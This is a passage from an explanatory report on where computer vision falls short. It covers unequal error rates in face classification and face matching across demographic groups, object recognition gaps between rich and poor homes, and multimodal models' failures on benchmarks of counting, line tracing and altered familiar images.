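The three firms released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that the firms' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's new rate was therefore about 3% or lower, and the other two firms' rates were 17% or lower. Overall error on the parliamentary portraits fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

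The follow-up also tested two firms that the first audit had not named. Amazon's system misclassified 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women's faces. The system from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 6.60% and 22.50%. Raji and Buolamwini point out that both firms lagged well behind those named in the first audit.

The firms named in the audit fixed their products quickly, while at least two products it left out, from Amazon and Kairos, still had the weakness. This is good evidence that publicity caused the repairs. However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved since then too. The named firms also knew which test they had done badly on, and the follow-up used the same portraits, so some of their gain may not carry over to other photographs.

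### Classifying a face and matching two faces

News reports often cited these results as proof that face recognition fails on Black women. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face recognition. Its researchers objected in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) that neither Gender Shades nor a similar study had tested face recognition.

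Gender Shades tested classifiers, whereas a recognition system compares two photographs. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and a second step scores how similar the two templates are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports that both photographs show the same person. The developer trains the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for photographs of different people, so it can compare people who were not in its training data.

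Verification compares one photograph with one other, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Identification searches a whole collection, called a gallery, for the person in a photograph. Both can fail in two ways:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it.

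Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. At a phone or a passport gate, a false non-match usually means the user has to try again, while a false match lets in an impostor. In a police search, a false match points to an innocent person.

### How one threshold treats groups differently

Almost every system applies the same threshold to everyone, because it usually cannot adjust the threshold for the person in the photograph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 40 and that scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. In group A, the average score between strangers is 20, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the average and about 1 comparison in 32,000 gives a false match. In group B, whose faces the network tells apart less well, the average is 25. The threshold is then only three standard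 deviations above the average, and about 1 comparison in 740 gives a false match, which is about 43 times the rate in group A.

Raising the threshold to 45 would lower group B's false match rate to 1 in 32,000. But if scores for two photographs of the same person average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, the false non-match rate would rise from 0.6% to 3.0% for everyone.

Real differences are about as large. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm, at a single threshold, falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from Poland and 1 in 1,550 from Ghana. The gap is wider when age and sex also differ. For the same algorithm and threshold, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives false match rates of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 (somewhat higher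 than the Polish rate in the talk).

Defenders of the technology reply that even the worse rates are often tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example with false match rates of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, which implies 0.01% for white men. Such differences may matter little for unlocking a phone, but in a search, each person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. At those rates, a search that makes 1,000 independent comparisons within the same group would produce at least one false match 63% of the time for Black women, 22% for Black men and 10% for white men.

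The make-up of the gallery matters too. For a person from group i who is not in the gallery, the chance of a false alarm is roughly

false alarm rate for group i ≈ sum over groups j of (people from group j in the gallery × false match rate between groups i and j)

NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman then raises a false alarm about 20% of the time and a search for a man 0.8% of the time, even though the gallery has fewer women. This calculation doesn't hold for some search algorithms, which adjust their scores to the gallery or don't compare the photograph with everyone in it. Some of these keep false alarm rates more even across groups.

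### NIST's tests since 2019

In the 2019 report, which serves as the baseline, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good portraits, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and more common among children and the elderly than among other adults. A few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false alarm rates between groups.

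Overall error has fallen since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, which uses NIST data up to March 2026, reports that error fell between 2020 and 2025 by a factor of three for verification and five for searches of police photographs. In January 2025, the best verification system missed 0.13% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.003%. By March 2026, the best system on police photographs missed 1 in 500 at a much stricter false match rate of one in a million. The same system missed about 1 in 30 when it searched visa photographs for matches to faces photographed at a kiosk.

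IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French developer, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest identification test. The leaders' scores aren't representative of every product, though. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs.

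The differences between groups have been harder to reduce. In NIST's table of March 2025, the ten most accurate verification systems had on average 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The most accurate system falsely matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, a rate 358 times that for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios between such narrow groups are noisy, and a few visa photographs filed under the wrong name could inflate them. The chief scientist of one leading company told the report's writers that the ratio between racial groups is nearer 1.5 in practice.

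The ratio between two groups' error rates can stay the same while both groups benefit. If error falls from 4% to 2% in one group and from 2% to 1% in another, the difference shrinks from two points to one, but the first group still has twice the error rate. The Federation of American Scientists tracked ratios by region, sex and age over successive versions of software from eight leading developers. Toshiba, IDEMIA and ROC, an American company, reduced all three. The ratios rose for SenseTime, a Chinese company, and the other four developers had mixed results. Developers can evidently reduce these ratios, but greater accuracy doesn't do so automatically.

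### Training data, cameras or the threshold

The best evidence that training data contributes to these errors is that the pattern depends on where developers work. Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual result. A network trained on few faces from a group learns less about how they differ, which would raise the similarity scores between different people in that group. Microsoft also improved its results on Gender Shades by balancing its data, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

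Training on equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't always produce equal error rates, and in some experiments lopsided training sets gave smaller gaps than balanced ones. Balance is also hard to define. One collection has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces appear larger in the pictures. Commercial developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't measure how much of the remaining gap comes from that data.

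Lighting and cameras mainly affect false non-matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin raises false non-matches, as does a camera set at the wrong height for very tall or short people. This fits the 2019 results. In police photographs taken with a standard set-up, false non-matches were lowest for white and African American people, while in lower-quality border photographs they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

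A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy is more optimistic. It cites the US border agency's finding that race, estimated from citizenship, had a "negligible" effect on its face matches at airports, and that better lighting had helped to reduce the differences by age and sex. But nearly all travellers present their own passport, so airport checks mostly reveal false non-matches. The large differences in false matches appear even in well-lit portraits, and better cameras would not remove them.

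The number of errors that the difference in scores produces depends on the threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon's system had matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs of other people, and that people of colour were over-represented among them. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, although it recommended 99% for police work, and that the gallery might have skewed the result. The ACLU answered that such a low default was itself dangerous. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. This reduces false matches for everyone, but it causes more missed matches and leaves the ratios between groups in place.

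### Human review of face matches

Police searches often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of faces, say the 50 most similar, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. Safety then depends on a reviewer's judgement of whether any of them match.

CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study, published in February 2026, in which David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test. They then compared people's judgements of how similar faces were with those of six commercial and open-source systems. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white. Dobolyi concludes that an average reviewer may be no better than the software and that employers should test reviewers' ability. As described,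 the study measured agreement, so it doesn't show how often reviewers catch a false match. Skilled reviewers who judge faces much as the software does might even miss some of the same errors.

The Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which people missed many of the software's errors, which tend to involve pairs of faces that anyone would find hard to judge. People are also worse at recognising faces of other races than their own, and combining the software's result with a less accurate person's judgement can lower accuracy. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, mostly of Black people. New York's police require specialists to review each match and treat it only as a lead, but officers still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man the victim first described, after the victim picked him out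 of a photo line-up. A witness's agreement is weak confirmation of a match because the search selects people who resemble the suspect.

### Household objects in poorer homes

Computer vision systems also make unequal errors on photographs without people. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. The systems were about ten percentage points less accurate for households earning less than $50 a month than for those earning more than $3,500. Some objects looked different, such as a bar of soap instead of a pump bottle, and others appeared in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

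Better general accuracy did not close this gap. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 100 models and found that accuracy differed by 7 to 20 points between world regions, even for CLIP models. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, because accuracy had risen faster in regions where it was already high. Retraining only the last layer on more representative photographs cut the gap by over two thirds, so the models had already learned much of what they needed to recognise these objects.

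### Scores and dates

Gender Shades tested three systems in 2017 and found error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In the 2019 follow-up, the same three systems had error rates of about 17% or lower for this group, while Amazon's was 31.37%. Neither audit reports a human error rate for comparison.

In December 2019, false match rates in face matching often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In March 2025, the ten best systems' false match rates still differed by an average factor of 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans. These figures summarise different sets of algorithms, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of change. Overall, the best verification systems missed a third as many true matches in 2025 as in 2020. NIST's tests have no human baseline.

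For household objects, the gap was about ten points between the poorest and richest homes in 2019, and 7 to 20 points between world regions in 2023. Neither study provides a human score for comparison.

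## Counting, tracing lines and comparing simple shapes

Most of the blind spots described so far concern naming what a picture shows. Multimodal language models have also failed to answer questions about number, position and outline in some drawings of only a few lines or circles. In 2024, a model that could read a menu in a photograph and work out what the beers on the table cost could still miscount the rings in a drawing like the Olympic logo.

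### BlindTest

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, took the idea for their test, BlindTest, from opticians' sight tests. An ordinary eye chart would have been too easy, because GPT-4o already did very well on charts with single, separate symbols. The drawings in BlindTest put simple shapes close together or make them overlap. The team tested four models on seven tasks and asked each question in two wordings. Accuracy in percent was:

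| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Name the letter inside a red oval | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
| Count how often two lines cross | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.5 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
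| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |

The circle and pentagon tests are two versions of the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 77.84%, and the four models averaged 58.07%. The paper lists an expected human score of 100%, which was not measured.

All four models could identify a red circle and read the word "Subdermatoglyphic" without error when each appeared alone. But when the circle surrounded one letter of a word, they named the wrong letter about a fifth of the time, and larger images made little difference.

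Spacing mattered much more. GPT-4o answered correctly 18% of the time when the gap between two circles was 5% of their diameter, and 96% of the time when it was half their diameter. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 70% to 100% over the same range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect on wider gaps but right only 64% of the time when the circles overlapped slightly, apparently because it tended to answer "no". On the line-crossing task, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet scored below 40% when the lines were closest and 100% when they were furthest apart. GPT-4o did no better when the lines were further apart, so crowding doesn't explain all of its errors.

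### Where the details disappear

A visual detail can be lost in a multimodal model's vision encoder, in the link to the language model or in the language model. The encoder may never record it, because the captions used to train CLIP-style encoders rarely state how wide a gap is or exactly where a line ends. The encoder may then produce almost the same list of numbers for two pictures that differ only in such a detail.

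Tong and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of this kind for a test called MMVP. CLIP represents the two pictures in each pair as nearly identical, although people can easily see the difference. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that multimodal models failed to distinguish such pictures. MMVP shows that encoders can cause errors, but not how often they do, because Tong and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that CLIP confuses.

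Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues hypothesise that the order of processing causes these errors. In most of these models, the encoder turns the image into numbers before the question plays any part. A person who wants to know whether two circles touch looks at the space between them, but the encoder has to summarise the whole image without any sign that this space matters.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, tested what the encoder retains. They showed models a grid of coloured squares, 512 pixels wide, and asked them to copy it as numbers, such as 0 for white, 1 for red and 2 for blue. GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of 6-by-6 grids without a mistake but none of the 9-by-9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 97.3% of the 9-by-9 grids, 69.7% of the 12-by-12 grids and none of the 20-by-20 grids. It still got 87.8% of the cells right at that largest size. With three colours, guessing gets a third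 of the cells right.

The open model Qwen3-VL-8B got only 35.0% of the cells right on 12-by-12 grids, hardly better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues then kept the weights of its encoder unchanged and trained a small convolutional network, called a probe, to read the colours from the encoder's output. The probe got every cell right on 32-by-32 grids, which have seven times as many cells. A probe on the encoder of another open model, InternVL3.5-8B, did equally well.

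For grids of this size, the result counts against both earlier explanations, because the encoder kept the details without access to the question. However, the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on coloured grids while the full model was not. The probe also used the encoder's output before the link compressed it, so some detail may be lost in the link.

Some errors arise even later, while the model writes its answer. The two open models made more mistakes towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that they lose track of their position in a long answer. Fu and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, found a related problem. Encoders represent depth and matching points between pictures well, but the models built on them often fail to use this information.

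### Errors at patch boundaries

Encoders lose detail on denser grids, and the losses depend on how they cut the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 512-pixel image has 32 patches in each direction, so each cell of a 32-by-32 grid fills exactly one patch. In a 40-by-40 grid, each cell is 12.8 pixels wide. The second cell in a row runs from pixel 12.8 to 25.6, so the patch boundary at pixel 16 cuts through it.

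The probes recovered cells that lay inside a patch more accurately than cells that a boundary cut in two. Accuracy therefore had peaks at 32 by 32 and 48 by 48 instead of falling steadily as the grids became denser. At 64 by 64, where each patch holds exactly four cells, accuracy was lower than at nearby sizes that don't line up with the patches. Zhang and colleagues explain that every cell in a 64-by-64 grid touches a boundary, whereas a misaligned grid has some cells that lie inside a patch without touching its boundary.

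The encoders also had weak areas that stayed in the same place whatever the grid size. Several of these were present before the developers joined the encoder to a language model. But all these losses appear on grids much denser than those on which the full models fail, so patch boundaries are probably not the main reason models miscount a few rings. They may still matter for small print or a detailed chart.

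### BabyVision

BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, covers a wider range of tasks and has a measured human baseline. Its 388 questions cover 22 types of task in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, picturing objects in three dimensions, and continuing patterns. The team started with about 100 examples based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. They then collected about 4,000 similar images from the web and discarded those that required reading or cultural knowledge. They kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on the answer.

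Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, although every model with an adjustable setting ran at its highest reasoning effort. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the hardest tasks and two easier ones:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
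| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Find identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Solve a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Find the odd figure out | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| Observe curves that cross | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |

There are fewer than 18 questions per type on average, so a single question can change a score by about six points, but the large gaps are still clear. Counting blocks requires allowing for blocks hidden behind others, and tracing a line requires staying on it at every crossing. In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described the route from the plastic cup in words ("to the left", "down") and reached the wrong bin, swapping the answers for the cup and the apple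 core.

To compare the models with children, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 pupils from one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds, and most other models scored lower than the three-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because they use only 20 questions and one school. They also don't support the paper's statement that three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", since the three-year-olds scored lower than a model that got half of the full test wrong.

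### The limits of reasoning in words

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". A model can easily put "a red car on a road" into words, but not the exact curve of an outline, so it loses such information when it reasons in language. The bottleneck can't be complete, because the language model receives the encoder's numbers rather than a written description. But its intermediate reasoning steps are in words, and these can go wrong, as they did in the answer to the rubbish puzzle.

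To test whether words were the main obstacle, the team adapted 280 of the questions for three image generators, which had to draw the solution on the picture, for example by tracing a path. The best one, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of them solved a single maze. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for written answers because the selection of questions and the grading differ, but drawing the answers clearly did not remove the difficulty.

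*VisRes Bench* (2025) provides better evidence that something goes wrong between seeing and reasoning. The models it tested reasoned well about problems described in text but scored close to chance on most tasks when they had to extract the same kind of information from images. Changing the image resolution did not remove the difference.

### Scores since January 2026

Later scores on BabyVision come mainly from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen released its Qwen3.5 series in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud lists scores of 52.3% and 43.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 model, presumably with and without a code interpreter. This tool lets a model write and run programs that can crop, enlarge, rotate or measure the image.

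On 3 August 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which compare it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Accuracy on BabyVision in percent was:

| Model | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4 | 81.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9 | 68.3 |
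| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0 | 91.3 |

Without the code interpreter, the share of the gap closed since January is

(82.0 − 49.7) / (94.1 − 49.7) = 32.3 / 44.4 = 73%

in about seven months. With it, Qwen3.8-Max reached 91.3%, which closes 94% of the gap. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with people, who did not have software to measure the pictures. The higher one is a better guide to what a user can get from a model that has the tool.

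The gain varies widely across developers. Without the tool, Claude Fable 5 scored below Gemini 3 Pro's result from January, although it was well ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on several programming tests in the same release notes. Better general ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of vision. Scores on CountQA, a separate counting test, were similarly spread, from 41.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 82.4% for Qwen3.8-Max.

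### What produced the gain

Longer reasoning can explain only a small part of the improvement. Gemini 3 Pro was already using its highest reasoning setting when it scored 49.7% on BabyVision. The version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons before answering scored 22.2%, compared with 19.5% for the version that doesn't.

Another test, *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), confirms this for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It contains 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests, some with abstract shapes and some with everyday objects. The tasks include rotating figures, continuing sequences and picturing objects in three dimensions. When the model changed from medium to high reasoning effort, its average rose from 67.3% to 70.9% on the abstract puzzles and from 66.1% to 67.0% on those with everyday objects. Its scores on three-dimensional puzzles fell by about five points. The researchers ran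 each setting only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Image tools have a much larger effect. They more than doubled the BabyVision scores of both Claude models. On VRIQ, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, improved as follows (accuracy in percent):

| Puzzles | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, all types | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Everyday objects, rotation | 40.2 | 91.8 |
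| Everyday objects, three dimensions | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Abstract shapes, all types | 33.8 | 50.4 |
| Abstract shapes, rotation | 41.9 | 68.2 |
| Abstract shapes, three dimensions | 23.8 | 35.2 |

With tools, o3 scored higher on everyday objects than any of the 2026 models did without them, the best of which scored 78.2%. A program can rotate a picture by an exact angle or compare two shapes pixel by pixel, so the model doesn't have to judge a small difference from the encoder's numbers. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the tools also gave o3 more computation. Abstract three-dimensional puzzles remained hard even with tools, while people scored 85.0% on them.

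Qwen3.8-Max scored 82.0% without a code interpreter, so tools can't directly explain its result. The most likely explanation is training on similar tasks. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 extra puzzles. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each puzzle several times and the training program adjusts it to favor the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. After about three days of training on eight chips, its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%.

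The improvement was uneven. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 45.0% on completing flat patterns but fell from 12.3% to 3.5% on tracing tangled lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly improves reasoning in words, which helps little with tracing. They think real progress will probably require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning.

Qwen's later results weaken that prediction. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision without tools, compared with 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of weights. According to its model card, Qwen3.8-27B is a language model with a vision encoder, built on the same architectural foundation as Qwen3.5. The 37-point gain therefore didn't require a larger model or a new architecture, which leaves training as the most plausible cause.

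The model card also suggests that the training was fairly specific. Between the same two models, the score rose by only 3.0 points on ERQA, a test of the visual understanding that robots need, and by 5.3 points on a test about scientific charts. The older model scored 62.5% on ERQA, so there was plenty of room for improvement. This pattern is consistent with training on puzzles like BabyVision's but doesn't prove that it happened. BabyVision's questions had also been public since January, and its images come from the web, so leakage could have contributed. On PerceptionBench, a newer test built from models' failures, Qwen3.8-Max scored only 63.5%.

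Improving the encoder seems to matter less than improving how the language model uses its output. In the grid experiments, the 8-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL used the same type of encoder, but the larger model got 62.4% of the cells right on 12-by-12 grids and the smaller one 35.0%. The 38-billion-weight version of InternVL3.5 has an encoder with 6 billion weights, compared with 300 million in the 14-billion-weight version, and a probe recovered more detail from the larger encoder. Yet the full 38-billion-weight model had an accuracy of 39.6% on 12-by-12 grids, compared with 46.2% for the 14-billion-weight version.

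### Perception errors and reasoning errors

A model can get a visual puzzle wrong because it misreads the picture or because it reasons badly about it. To separate the two, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues selected 209 VRIQ puzzles that show everyday objects and can be described completely in words without giving away the rule. They asked five models to describe each puzzle and then solve it. GPT-5.2 judged the models' descriptions against ones that people had checked, and its verdicts matched human judgements 92.8% of the time.

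All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column follows from the other figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 184 of the 209 puzzles. It described 177 correctly and solved 156 of those, so it must have solved 28 of the 32 it described wrongly.

| Model | Solved | Described correctly | Solved after a correct description | Solved after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion weights) | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23 |
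| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |

LLaVA mostly misread the pictures. Of its 153 wrong answers, 141 followed a faulty description. But among the newest models, 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 wrong answers and 16 of Claude Opus 5's 19 followed a correct description. The remaining errors on these puzzles therefore seem to come mainly from reasoning.

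However, the method works less well for the newest models. A faulty description hardly lowered their chance of answering correctly, whereas GPT-4o nearly always answered incorrectly after giving one. The newer models must often have extracted the necessary details without writing them down correctly, so their descriptions are a poor guide to what they perceived.

Supplying a correct description raised LLaVA's accuracy on sequence puzzles by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 28.4, but it raised GPT-4o's by no more than 5.9 points on any type of puzzle. GPT-4o still got 10% to 17% of the puzzles wrong, depending on the type. This agrees with the earlier result that weak models lack information from the picture and stronger ones also make mistakes with information they have.

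The 209 puzzles leave out rotation and three-dimensional objects because words can't describe these well enough. They are also the puzzles with everyday objects on which image tools helped o3 most. The finding that reasoning errors now dominate therefore doesn't extend to tangled lines, stacked blocks or nearly touching circles, where perception may still be the larger problem.

### Scores and dates

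On BlindTest, the best model scored 77.84% in 2024, against an expected human score of 100%. The release notes for Qwen3.8-Max give scores for BabyVision but not for BlindTest, so they don't show how much of that gap has closed.

On BabyVision, the best score rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to 82.0% in August 2026 without a code interpreter, and to 91.3% with one. Adults scored 94.1%, so the models closed 73% of the gap with adults without the tool and 94% with it.

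On the VRIQ benchmark, 20 people scored 90.3% on abstract puzzles and 97.7% on puzzles with everyday objects. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 30.3% and 54.3%, and the best 2026 models without tools scored 70.9% and 78.2%. The newer models closed 68% of the gap between GPT-4o and people on the abstract puzzles and 55% on the everyday ones. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report both generations' scores in the same 2026 paper, so the comparison doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement.

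## Reporting what is expected instead of what is shown

Multimodal models miscount rings and stacked blocks in neutral drawings, but they can also miscount the parts of a familiar subject because they rely on what they have learned about it instead of the picture. A model that recognises a dog may answer that it has four legs even if the picture shows five. What a model expects before it takes the picture into account is called a prior, and a language prior is one learned from text. The prior is usually right for ordinary photographs, so this weakness appears only when a picture departs from it.

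### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a test made from 1,392 altered or unusual images, including copies at three sizes. An image generator added a leg to 91 animals and changed the logos on shoes and cars, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Programs added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, changed one chess piece in a starting position, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. Two other tasks used optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern around it. People rejected unclear images. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", gave no hint of a trick.

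The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the test images they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar one, such as three stripes for Adidas. The table gives the averages in percent:

| Subject | Correct | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
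| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The illusions inflate the overall average. Half of them are unaltered and the questions have only two answers, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50% on them. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4%.

Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by only 2.70 points, and telling them not to rely on prior knowledge raised it by 1.87. The errors were also systematic. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times, about 93% of the answers matched the model's most frequent answer to that question. The two models' stated confidence averaged 91%, so it would not have helped a user spot the errors.

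### How a strong prior overrules a correct observation

Bayes' rule gives the best answer when an expectation and an observation disagree. Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, and the visual evidence is fairly good. It indicates five legs in 90% of the pictures that show five and in 5% of those that show four.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 dog pictures, 100 show a dog with five legs. The visual evidence indicates five legs in 90 of those, but also in 4,995 of the 99,900 normal pictures. When the evidence indicates five legs, the dog therefore has five in only 90 of 5,085 cases, or 1.8%. "Four" is the better answer on average, even though it is wrong for the five-legged dogs.

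The same evidence is enough when there is no strong prior. If a drawing is equally likely to contain four or five bars, evidence for five is right 94.7% of the time. For the dog, a warning that one picture in ten shows five legs would weaken the prior and raise the probability of five from 1.8% to 67%. Without the warning, a closer look that cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.01% would raise it to 90%.

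Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but changing the prior alone can change their answers. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives an example with a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her face. Rewording the caption without changing its meaning lowered the prior probability of the word "nose" from 99.8% to 14.8%, and the model's answer for the same picture changed from "nose" to "face". The paper presents this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often rewording changes the answer.

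People are more likely to report what they expect when they see a picture only briefly. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50.0% of the time and gave the familiar number 34.4% of the time. With 2 seconds, they were right 93.8% of the time and gave the familiar number 5.0% of the time. In both conditions they knew how many legs a dog normally has, so the longer look must have made the difference.

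Models may encode more of what an image shows than their answers suggest. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the encoder's information. That is plausible, but the classifier was trained on 5,598 generated pictures and may have picked up traces that the image editor left when it added a leg. If so, 95.3% overstates how well the encoder represents the legs themselves.

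### Matched pairs of original and altered pictures

A model may give a wrong count because it reports what it expects or because it counts poorly. To separate the two, testers can ask the same question about two pictures that differ only in the part to be counted. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 such pairs for *CounterCount*. For each pair, an image generator drew a familiar subject and then changed the number of one part, such as a cat's tail, while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. Most counts are small, because models count small numbers best.

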